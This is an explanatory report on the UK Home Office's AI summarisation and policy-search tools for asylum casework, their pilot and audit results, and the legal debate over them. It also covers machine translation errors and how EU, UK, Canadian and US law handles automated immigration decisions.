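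The policy search covers the Home Office's country notes, which describe the risks particular groups face in a country, and its answers to officers' earlier requests for information. An officer types a question, and the software finds relevant passages and writes an answer. The officer is then supposed to open the full note. Pilot users judged that 82% of queries produced enough information and references, so the answers seem easier to trace to their sources than the interview summaries.

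A short answer can omit an important condition. Suppose a country note says the police can usually protect people in government-held towns. If the answer leaves out "in government-held towns", an officer may conclude that a farmer from a district run by gunmen could have gone to the police.

### How a summary can change a claim

Suppose the farmer whose harvests failed reaches the UK and describes the armed groups in his asylum interview. The table compares three of his answers with the matching lines of a summary, all invented for this example.

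| His answer | Line in the summary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "They took grain from every house. In June my brother refused. They called him a government man and shot him." | Armed men killed his brother in June for refusing to hand over grain. | Drops the accusation |
| "My cousin went to the police. I was too afraid." | He reported the killing to the police. | Merges two people |
| "They first came in March. After the funeral, in July, they told me I was next. I left in August." | Armed men came in March and threatened to kill him. He left in August. | Moves the threat |

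Without the accusation, the killing looks like ordinary extortion rather than persecution for a political opinion. If the farmer later explains that he never went to the police, he will seem to contradict himself. A man who flees a month after a death threat is also easier to believe than one who stays for five months.

The summary reads smoothly and contains no invented events. An officer who compared it closely with the transcript could find all three errors, but the missing accusation would be the hardest to notice because nothing in the summary hints at it.

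Research cited in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on the two tools, suggests why such errors happen. Language models can overlook the middle of a long text, misread ambiguous words and miss what a speaker implies. They are also trained mainly on English-language texts and can be less accurate about other cultures. People make these mistakes too, so it would be useful to compare how often people and the tools make them when working from real interviews.

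### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who used each tool with colleagues who did not.

| | Summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
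| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes were a 32% saving, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while officers were writing decisions. The savings are substantial, but caseworkers reported the figures themselves, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available, so they may not be typical. It concluded that it needed a larger sample to tell whether the tools were worth their cost.

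Caseworkers had mixed views of the summaries. Just 26 answered a survey after the first phase. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep using the tool. Only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23%, about six people, were not fully confident in it. The evaluators discarded the second survey because only six of the 45 caseworkers replied.

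Of the 39 respondents, 79% were confident that the policy search tool's answers accurately reflected the country notes, and two (5%) were not. Just over half wanted to continue using the tool. These responses measure users' trust in the tool, and the evaluation does not report separately how many of its answers were wrong.

In the pilot, technical specialists checked every interview summary before caseworkers saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The Home Office later reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar share met its standards with and without the tool. This is some evidence that summaries do no obvious harm after an expert has screened them. But because caseworkers never received the rejected summaries, the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one, and specialists do not screen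 every summary in normal use.

The Home Office's measure of decision quality was also unreliable. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the chief inspector of borders and immigration, calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the standard, while the department's own figure was 62%. Senior caseworkers who reviewed the quality checks on decisions found only 38% of the checks satisfactory. The rate was even lower in the previous 12 months, which included most of the pilot. With such a noisy measure, a small sample could easily miss a moderate rise or fall in quality.

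### What checks found after the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures do not account for the other 19. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 of them (15% of the original 203) failed again.

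The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced in those months. Open Rights Group calculated that specialists checked 0.3% of them, based on an estimate of 70,000 cases. Even at that small percentage, 203 summaries would be enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate if they were chosen at random.

According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the organisation considers both 22% and 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, though it acknowledges that the test for failure was unclear. In September the Home Office explained that a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. The marking form also has a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low score there cannot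 make a summary fail.

The pilot and the later checks therefore measured different things, so the figures do not prove that the tool got worse. A rambling but accurate summary could fail the later checks, and a tidy one that left out the accusation against the farmer's brother might pass. Still, the department's own specialists rejected a sizeable share of the live summaries they checked, and the same kinds of fault presumably occur in the many thousands they did not check.

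Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The department also regularly checks whether officers considered all the evidence in a case, but these checks don't cover the summary itself.

Oversight of the policy search is weaker still. In April 2026 the minister then responsible told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that specialists were still testing the search (Norris, 2026). His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had ended, according to EIN.

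It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures do not show that the summaries slowed caseworkers down, because the queue had halved in the year to June, leaving fewer and possibly harder cases. But they do not yet confirm the time savings measured in the pilot either.

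### The legal opinion

Open Rights Group commissioned the legal opinion from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and published it in March 2026. Their main argument about fairness has six steps:

1. A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, so the law demands a very fair procedure.
2. An officer must consider everything relevant in the applicant's account and the evidence about their country.
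3. The tools write new text that may omit or distort this material, and officers may rely on it.
4. The Home Office does not tell applicants that it is using the tools.
5. It does not show them the summaries.
6. Applicants therefore have no chance to correct a mistake before the decision, although they know their own account best.

The barristers conclude that applicants have a right to know whether and how the Home Office uses AI on their claims, and to see what it produces. They consider the current practice likely to be unlawful and argue that it may also breach data protection law, which lets people see and correct information about themselves.

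The Home Office accepts that it does not tell applicants about the AI summaries. It argues that it doesn't need to, because the summary is an extra aid and the officer must still review the whole transcript. Applicants or their lawyers can get the transcript and the recording, so they can challenge errors in the original record. A spokesperson told WIRED magazine that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation".

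The dispute is therefore mostly about the third step. The barristers concede that officers who use a summary meet their duty to consider the evidence if they still read all the source material properly. They doubt that this happens, because officers who checked every line against the transcript would save little time. The pilot gives this doubt some support, since officers saved time by spending less of it reviewing transcripts.

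That suggests officers skip pages but does not prove it. People read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. This explanation is most plausible when an officer is returning to an interview she conducted herself. In the UK, though, one officer may conduct the interview and another decide the claim, and caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42.2% a year in the period to May 2025. An officer new to a file may read the summary before any other version of the story, and it can influence what she looks for in the transcript.

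The government could also argue that applicants have no general right to see an officer's private notes, and that a summary is much the same thing. The comparison is imperfect, because an officer has to read or hear the account before writing notes on it. A judge would probably want evidence of how officers use the summaries in practice. No court has yet ruled on the opinion's argument, which relies on public information about the tools. The organisation that commissioned the opinion campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions.

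The barristers suggest a safer design, an index that lists the paragraphs where an applicant mentions, for example, torture. It would direct the officer to the farmer's own words about his brother and cousin. The index could still miss a passage, but it could not merge two people into one or change the date of a threat from July to March.

### What officials have disclosed and the inspector's position

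*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the AI Playbook, the government's own guidance on using AI. The department explained that the pilots began before the guidance appeared in February 2025. That is a fair reason for not applying it in 2024, but both tools reached the whole workforce after it was published.

Neither tool was on the government's public register of algorithms by October 2026. The Home Office explained that development began before registration became compulsory and that it was completing the records retrospectively. In April, Tapp said in another ministerial answer, *Asylum* (2026), that the department had not decided whether to publish its data protection assessments. It has since released them only in redacted form.

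Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays WIRED's report that the borders inspectorate asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing the topics it will inspect next year. The inspectorate has not announced an investigation and would not confirm which topics it was considering. It acknowledged the concerns and pointed to its 2025 finding that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied.

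In July 2026, a judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child. The case shows that an officer can miss invented material and rely on it in a refusal. It is not evidence about either tool's error rate, because it is not known whether either one produced the document.

### What a newer model could and could not fix

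GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026. A newer model would probably invent fewer details, make better use of the middle of a long transcript and confuse the farmer with his cousin less often. The Home Office could measure any improvement by giving both models the same transcripts and having specialists mark the results without knowing which model wrote them.

Other faults come from how the department has set up the tools, and a better model alone would not fix them. Applicants cannot see the summaries. The summaries also lack page references, which the designers could add to the current tool. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) criticises the policy search for summarising country notes that are themselves summaries and are slow to update. If fighting reached the farmer's district last month and the note is a year old, even a perfect summary of the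 note would be out of date.

A model also cannot recover facts that the interviewer never asked about. Tuckett found that 64% of interviews met the quality standard in the year to October 2025, and that some interviewers had asked applicants to limit their answers. If an officer cuts the farmer off before he mentions the accusation against his brother, the accusation will not appear in the transcript or the summary.

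Fewer errors could also make officers less watchful. An officer who finds a mistake in every fifth summary has a reason to keep checking, but may stop if only one summary in 200 has a mistake. The better model would probably still do less harm overall, but officers would be more likely to miss the errors that remain.

The Home Office may soon have to switch models. WIRED reported that the tools are built on GPT-4 and that OpenAI will retire that model in January 2027. If the retirement affects the version the department uses, the pilot results will be for a tool it no longer uses.

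### Machine translation

The farmer's interview transcript records an interpreter's live translation of his answers into English, so a summary of it is a third version of his account. The Home Office is also introducing software to help transcribe interviews, and Open Rights Group notes that there is no public information on its accuracy for different groups. In a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, five commercial speech recognition systems of that time got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones.

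Machine translation has already damaged asylum claims in the United States. In 2023 the news site Rest of World reported on a Pashto-speaking woman who told interviewers she had been alone during an event. An automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, which implied that others were with her. A court refused her claim because the two accounts did not match, and a human translator later traced the mismatch to the tool.

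The Guardian reported another case that year. A woman seeking protection from her abusive father had called him "mi jefe", which some Spanish speakers use for "my dad", but the software translated it literally as "my boss". These cases came from a group that provides human translators for refugees, so they show how errors can harm a claim but not how common such errors are.

Sometimes a sentence doesn't contain the information that English requires. Dari and Farsi use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator has to work out from the context whether a man or a woman made a threat. The Ethiopian calendar runs seven or eight years behind the one used in Europe, so if software translates an Ethiopian applicant's words correctly but leaves the year unchanged, an arrest will appear to have happened years earlier than it did. An interpreter can ask which calendar the applicant means,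 but document translation software usually produces an answer without asking.

Translation models learn largely from texts that exist in two languages, and there are far fewer of these for Tigrinya or Pashto than for Spanish. The effect showed in a 2021 study by Breena Taira and colleagues, in which native speakers judged Google Translate's versions of hospital discharge instructions. Google Translate preserved the meaning in 94% of the Spanish translations, 67.5% of the Farsi ones and 55% of the Armenian ones. Those results are now old, and they concern translation out of English, while most asylum evidence has to be translated into it.

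Language models have since made translation much better. In the 2024 contest at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was first or joint first in nine of 11 language pairs, and stronger models have followed. But none of those pairs included Dari, Pashto, Somali or Tigrinya. FLORES-200, a widely used test that Meta released in 2022, covers all four, but its sentences come from edited news, travel guides and educational pages for children, which are much tidier than a frightened person's spoken account. An asylum authority would need to test a system on recorded interviews and count errors in names, dates and who did what to whom, because a translation can get a high average score even if it gets a pronoun wrong.

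Machine translation is still useful when an error is easy to catch. A lawyer with 2,000 messages from a client's phone could use it to find the 20 that matter, then pay a person to translate those. It can also help an applicant understand an appointment letter the same day. Human interpreters make mistakes too, especially if they speak a different dialect from the applicant. In rare languages, there may be no interpreter for weeks. The danger is greatest when an officer treats an unchecked translation as the applicant's exact words and looks for contradictions in it.

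### Similar tools in other countries

US officials have used machine translation to vet refugees. In 2019 ProPublica published an internal manual that told officers to use Google Translate on refugees' foreign-language social media posts. Google warned users that the service was not meant to replace human translators. Jokes, slang and quoted song lyrics are hard to translate even in languages that translation software covers well, and the person who wrote the post was not there to explain it.

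Elsewhere in Europe, authorities have used software to search interview records without rewriting them. Germany's asylum authority has a tool that scans transcripts for passages that officers may need to report to the security services. The Dutch immigration service uses Case Matcher to search earlier files for similar accounts, according to Derya Ozkul's *Automating Immigration and Asylum* (2023). Case Matcher can help officers treat similar cases consistently, but it can also make honest applicants look suspicious, as can the American software that compares asylum statements. Both tools point officers to existing text, so an officer can read the original passage and check whether the match is real.

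## What the law requires and how people challenge automated decisions

The translation error in the Pashto speaker's case was discovered only after a court had refused her claim. To challenge a decision shaped by software, a person has to find out that an authority used the software, get reasons she can dispute, see the evidence behind them, and reach someone who can change the outcome. The EU, the UK, Canada and the United States all provide some of these things, but few applicants get all four.

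### Finding out that an authority used software

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed law on the subject. It bans some uses of AI, such as most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk. A list by the EU agency eu-LISA (2024) gives the four high-risk uses in migration, which come from the Act's Annex III:

1. lie detectors and similar tools
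2. systems that assess whether a traveller poses a security risk, a health risk or a risk of irregular migration
3. systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
4. systems that detect, recognise or identify people, apart from checks on travel documents.

A border authority may therefore use a lie detector if it meets the Act's conditions. The European Commission's page of official examples, *Migration, asylum and border control management*, classifies many other tools as high-risk, including software that ranks visa applicants by predicted risk of overstaying and software that infers a speaker's origin. If AI identifies risky groups and a simple fixed rule then flags their members, the Commission treats the combination as high-risk, so splitting a system in two does not avoid the rules.

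Tools that only prepare material for an official can be exempt from high-risk classification. The Commission's examples include transcription, translation and neutral summaries, but a summary tool loses the exemption if it adds anything that was not in the applicant's statements. A language model that confuses a farmer with his cousin adds such material, even though nobody intended it to. It is unclear how many such mistakes would make the tool high-risk.

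Authorities will have to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support a decision about them. Applicants will not be able to look this up themselves, because the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 49* puts migration systems in a secure, non-public section of the EU's AI database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Secrecy makes it harder for forgers and smugglers to learn what the software looks for, but a public entry could name a tool and its purpose without revealing that.

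Canada is more open about some of its systems. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy in force since 2019, requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Departments must also notify the people affected, explain decisions and offer a way to contest them. The assessment gives each system one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest. The immigration department has published assessments of its visitor visa models. But the Directive is not a statute, so the government enforces it and an applicant cannot simply sue over a breach.

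### When the EU rules take effect

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The amendment did not change the separate date for large EU databases, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

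| Migration system | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| High-risk system new to the market from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Public authority's high-risk system already in use before then, such as Germany's dialect software | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| AI within a large EU database, such as Eurodac, in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

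These dates give authorities an incentive to launch systems early. A visa ministry that introduces a new scoring tool in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, while one that waits until January 2028 must do so immediately. According to a recital in the amendment, the deadline depends on when the first unit of a given model went on the market, so a ministry could buy an older product in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

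### When a decision counts as "solely automated"

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and protects people whatever their nationality. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

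When someone challenges an automated decision, the government can usually answer that an officer made it. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

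The court noted that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The court also worried that people could lose the protection of Article 22 if the law treated the agency's score as mere preparation and only the bank's refusal as a decision, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains.

A visa refusal can therefore fall under Article 22 even when an officer signs it. But most of the visa systems with published figures would probably not meet the SCHUFA test for an automated decision, because officers depart from the software's output too often. Even in the Dutch intensive track, officers refused only about a third of applications. A risk profile could make refusal much more likely and still not count as an automated decision. The gap in protection is also smaller when the same ministry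 scores the applicant and makes the decision, because the applicant can put all her questions to that ministry. ETIAS looks more like the SCHUFA arrangement, because an EU unit checks the matches and national officials then decide.

### Getting reasons that a person can dispute

People who do fall under Article 22 have a strong right to an explanation. The CJEU ruled on this right in a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. It must describe the "procedure and principles" behind the result, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

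Handing over a complicated formula would not satisfy this test. The court suggested that it could be enough to show how different personal data would have changed the result. A useful answer for a visa applicant might be that the model used her age, city and job, and would have put her in the fast track if she had held the job for two years instead of six months. If she had actually held it for three years, she could then point out the mistake.

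Article 86 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets people ask for the main elements of a harmful decision and the role that a high-risk system played in it, even if an officer made the decision with the software's help. National or EU law may restrict this right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar one. The two rights overlap less in migration, where officers sign most refusals. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, though not Article 86 itself, so the right will probably have little effect before December 2027.

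### The UK's 2025 data law

British law contained the same Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, as long as they inform the person and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. Such decisions require either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contractual or legal basis. Almost every asylum claim contains sensitive data, but many visitor visa applications do not, because nationality does not count as sensitive. The new law therefore leaves the Home Office more room to automate visa refusals than asylum refusals.

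The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". This is clearer than the old wording, since an officer merely clicking "confirm" would not count as meaningful involvement. But ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful, so the government could help define the limits on its own software. The Home Office's asylum summaries probably fall outside these rules because a caseworker decides, which is one reason the barristers who criticised the summaries relied so heavily on the general duty to act fairly.

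### Chinook in the Canadian courts

Lawyers usually challenge immigration decisions under much older rules about fairness and reasons. Canada's immigration department developed its Chinook software in 2018 as applications rose, and cases about it show how far those rules apply. In *Mehrara v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada described Chinook as a tool based on Microsoft Excel. One module arranges details from applications, such as age and marital status, in columns. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt.

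The department says Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions, which would put it outside the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. But the Directive also covers technology that assists an official's judgement, and Chinook's menu of refusal reasons may do that.

Court challenges to the use of Chinook itself in Canadian immigration decisions have mostly failed. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews several cases from 2023. In *Haghshenas*, the court found that an officer had made the decision and held that using AI would not in itself make a decision unreasonable. In *Raja*, the applicant could not show that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. But in *Safarian*, an applicant won because the officer's stock phrases did not logically explain the decision.

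Fatemah Mehrara's case combined these arguments. She had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it, and a Canadian university had accepted her for a master's degree in management. She planned to bring her son, while her husband stayed in Iran. An officer refused her a study permit, finding that her ties to Iran seemed weak and that the course did not fit her career. According to the notes, the officer had processed the file "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

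Justice Battista set the refusal aside in October 2024. The officer had not explained why Mehrara would have less reason to go home if her son travelled with her and her husband did not. The officer had also not addressed Mehrara's detailed description of how the course would help her start another business.

The judge rejected her argument about Chinook as speculative. It relied on her lawyer's estimate of how little time the officer could have spent on the file, which the government disputed. Courts normally presume that an officer considered all the evidence, and the judge refused to drop that presumption for files processed with Chinook. But he said it should not be hard to rebut when the officer's reasons leave out something important.

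### Seeing the evidence

Mehrara had also asked for the officer's working notes, the Chinook spreadsheet and any risk indicators. The department deletes Chinook's material daily, so it had nothing to hand over. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* reports that the court in an earlier case, *Ocran*, had left open whether missing spreadsheets make the official record incomplete.

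The judge found that Mehrara did not need the missing material, because she could show the officer's mistake by comparing her application with the reasons given. He saw the working notes as reminders, like a note stuck to a file, and found that the rest of the spreadsheet repeated information kept elsewhere.

Risk indicators are more worrying. Another program searches old applications for patterns linked to bad outcomes, which include fraud but also a possible refugee claim. Staff can turn those patterns into risk indicators, which are warnings on new files. Mehrara's file had none, and the court heard evidence that the patterns are checked for bias before they become warnings. The judge cautioned that missing material could matter in a case with a risk indicator, and that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". An applicant has to prove that the tool affected her case, but the department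 may have destroyed the records she needs within a day.

In the EU, someone whose claim fails in the accelerated asylum procedure has between five and ten days to appeal, depending on the country. If she asks for her data under the GDPR, the authority has a month to answer and can extend that by two months. She may therefore have to appeal before she learns what the software produced, and hope that she can add the evidence later.

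Authorities can also refuse to disclose material. In the UK, an exemption lets the Home Office withhold personal data if releasing it would harm immigration control. British courts twice found that the exemption lacked proper safeguards, and the government rewrote it in 2024. Much of the iBorderCtrl file stayed closed to Patrick Breyer because of commercial secrecy. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling offers a better method for individual cases. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

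One applicant's file can rarely show that a system treats a whole group unfairly. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act may help because it lets equality bodies obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises it. It also allows users of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process data on ethnicity and other sensitive traits to check for bias, but it does not require them to check.

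### Reaching someone who can change the outcome

The quickest way to correct a mistaken automated decision is for the officer reviewing it to notice the mistake. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The provision does not set a minimum review time per file, so an officer with six minutes may have the legal power to override the software but too little time to check whether she should.

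The EU AI Act requires two people to check a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera that picks a face out of a crowd. The requirement doesn't cover risk scores, dialect reports or lie detectors. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second check for biometric identification in migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

If the officer does not correct the error, the next step is usually a court, and courts differ in what they can do. In an EU asylum appeal, judges examine the facts as well as the law, so they can hear new evidence about someone's dialect or age. A Canadian judge reviewing a visa refusal normally asks only whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair. Mehrara won her case more than nine months after it began, but this only gave her the right to have a different officer decide again on her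 study permit.

American law protects people unevenly, and courts will rarely review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. Sandra Muñoz, a US citizen, learned only through a lawsuit that officials had refused her Salvadoran husband a visa because they suspected him of gang membership, which he denied. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that she could not challenge the refusal because she had no constitutional right to have him admitted to the country. Nothing suggests that software was involved, but courts would be just as unlikely to review a refusal based on a risk score.

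Someone fighting removal from inside the United States has more protection. She is entitled to a reasonable opportunity to examine the evidence against her, and can normally appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court. That court must accept the findings of fact unless any reasonable decision-maker would be compelled to disagree. If the immigration judge relies on a faulty translation, the resulting finding will be hard to overturn on appeal.

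No US federal statute matches Article 22. A 2025 White House memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI, oversee it and offer people a way to appeal, but agencies can waive these requirements and individuals cannot enforce them in court. Group lawsuits can succeed, as the New York detention case did. But in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that lower courts generally cannot issue class-wide injunctions restricting how officials carry out the main detention and removal laws.

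### What governments may relax in an emergency

The EU's crisis regulation is part of the same 2024 reform as the 20% rule. A country can use it when mass arrivals stop a well-prepared asylum system from functioning, or when a hostile state or group pushes migrants towards its border to destabilise it. A country can also use the regulation when abnormal and unforeseeable events prevent it from meeting its obligations. A flood that destroyed reception centres might qualify on that last ground, but a gradual rise in climate displacement that experts had predicted for years probably would not.

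The country must ask the European Commission, and the Council, where national governments sit, authorises the measures for up to a year in total. Officials may then take up to four weeks to register a claim and can extend the border procedure from 12 weeks to 18. During mass arrivals, they can also use that procedure for nationalities with recognition rates of up to 50%. At that threshold, half the applicants would be entitled to protection, yet all of them could spend months in a procedure meant for weak claims.

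The EU's crisis regulation does not suspend non-refoulement, the individual examination of claims or the right to appeal, and it contains no exception to the GDPR or the AI Act. The European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman treatment, including sending people to face either, and allows no exception for emergencies. Governments don't always follow the EU's procedure, though. In March 2025, before the crisis regulation applied, Poland used a national law to suspend most asylum applications at its border with Belarus.

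The AI Act has its own emergency exception. According to RGPD's *Article 46*, an online copy of the provision, a supervisory authority can allow the use of a high-risk system before completion of its conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial assets and infrastructure. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before they ask for permission, but they must stop and discard the results if permission is refused.

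The Act's *Recital 130*, which explains the exception, mentions climate change as a reason society may need new technology quickly. Applying the exception to an asylum backlog would be a stretch, because a backlog is not on the list of reasons. The supervisory authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's main requirements, including human oversight. For most migration systems, the exception would save little time because the developer carries out the assessment itself. *Recital 60* adds that governments must never use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or non-refoulement, though a recital only guides how courts read the law.

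The transition dates leave a much larger gap than the emergency rules do. If applications rose sharply in 2028, an authority could keep using most of its existing software without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, and it would not have to declare a crisis to do so.

### Is existing administrative law enough?

Some lawyers see little need for special rules about AI. Administrative law already requires officials to consider the evidence, treat people fairly and give adequate reasons, whatever tools they use. Karas and Asadi call the Canadian court's approach "cautious and conventional", and the court gave Mehrara a remedy without deciding whether Chinook counts as AI. The German phone ruling and the New York injunction also rested on general legal duties, and the Home Office dropped its visa streaming tool after a challenge based mainly on equality law. General duties also cover simple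 spreadsheets and nationality lists, which a law about AI may miss.

That argument works well when the mistake is visible in the reasons, but less well for triage by nationality. An officer may refuse a woman in the slow queue over a real gap in her bank statements that nobody would have looked for in the fast queue. A court would probably uphold the refusal because the reasons would match the evidence, and nothing in her file would show the unequal treatment.

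Existing law could deal with more of these cases if applicants had better information. If the ministry had told the woman in her refusal letter which queue she was in and why, and had kept the records, she could have made an ordinary discrimination claim. New rights to notice and preserved evidence would therefore help applicants more than a new definition of unfairness. These rights would not help people who cannot find a lawyer before the deadline, or who never sue because a second application is cheaper.

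## What a sharp rise in claims does to human review

Most of these legal protections depend on a person who has enough time, such as an officer who can override the software or a judge who can look at the facts again. A surge, meaning a rise in applications that is faster than an authority can add trained staff, takes that time away. The argument that climate change makes this a danger has four steps:

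1. Climate stress will raise applications faster than authorities can train staff.
2. Authorities will then rely more on software.
3. Officers will spend less time on each case.
4. More mistakes will reach the final decision.

The claim about climate has the least evidence behind it. Past surges had other causes, but they are a good test of the rest.

### Why staff fall behind

Most people who flee disasters stay in their own country, and nobody can reliably forecast how many will apply for asylum abroad. The best-documented surges in asylum claims followed wars and political decisions. Even these are hard to separate from climate, because researchers disagree about whether a severe drought helped to cause the Syrian war.

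An authority can also fall behind before the applicants arrive. Germany's asylum authority, BAMF, entered 2015 with about 170,000 undecided cases. It had asked for almost 1,000 extra posts in the 2014 budget and got 300. In the UK, a 2023 law barred people who had arrived illegally from staying, but the plan to remove them to Rwanda had not started. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) explains that this halted decisions on people who had arrived illegally since early March 2023. By the time decisions resumed in July 2024, the pause had created another backlog.

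Hiring does not solve the problem quickly. Home Office managers told the auditors that new caseworkers take seven months on average to become fully effective. Tuckett found that caseworkers who left typically did so after about 11 months, which would give the department about four months of fully effective work from each.

Slow environmental change could be easier to plan for than a war. If a region dries out over twenty years, an asylum authority has time to recruit staff, provided the finance ministry will pay for them before the applications come. But fighting over the last wells could still drive people abroad within weeks. These points are inferred rather than observed.

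### Germany in 2015 and 2016

Asylum applications in Germany rose from 202,834 in 2014 to 476,649 in 2015 and 745,545 in 2016, according to the Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge's *Schlüsselzahlen Asyl 2017*. Many of those who applied in 2016 had arrived the year before.

BAMF grew from about 2,100 employees in 2014 to about 9,000 around the end of 2016, so its headcount eventually rose faster than applications, but its supply of experienced staff did not. About 3,000 of the 9,000 had six-month contracts, and only about 400 of them later got permanent posts, according to figures in the German government's answer to members of parliament, *Qualität der Asylentscheidungen des Bundesamtes für Migration und Flüchtlinge der Jahre 2016/2017* (2019). The army also lent BAMF more than 500 soldiers.

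BAMF cut its 12-week course for decision-makers to five weeks for people who would both interview and decide, four for those who would only write decisions, and three for those who would only interview. A total of 2,923 employees took a short course between January 2016 and April 2017. The curriculum appears in another government answer, the Bundesregierung's *Erkenntnisse und Konsequenzen aus den Enthüllungen hinsichtlich des rechtsextremistischen Netzwerkes* (2017). Trainees on the short courses practised easy cases but not difficult ones. The short courses also dropped a European module on assessing evidence and the chance to sit in on real interviews.

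By 2017 the guideline at BAMF, Germany's asylum agency, was for each employee to hold three interviews or decide the cases of 3.5 people a day. The agency had decided many cases without an interview. According to members of parliament, it decided 250,000 Syrian cases from a written questionnaire.

The government defended the short courses by saying that the temporary staff had mainly decided simpler cases within a narrow field, using template texts and working under experienced colleagues. BAMF went back to 12 weeks of training once its staff had to handle claims from a wider range of countries. The defence is reasonable, but it means the short training suited only the caseload BAMF expected.

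The best-known failure involved an applicant who was interviewed. Franco A., a German army officer posing as a Syrian, spoke no Arabic and gave his account in French. His interviewer was a soldier on loan who had three weeks' training and had conducted four interviews. A second employee, on loan from the federal employment agency with four weeks' training, granted him subsidiary protection. The file contains no question from this employee about Franco A.'s nationality. The interpreter later recalled that Franco A. had spoken German with a French accent.

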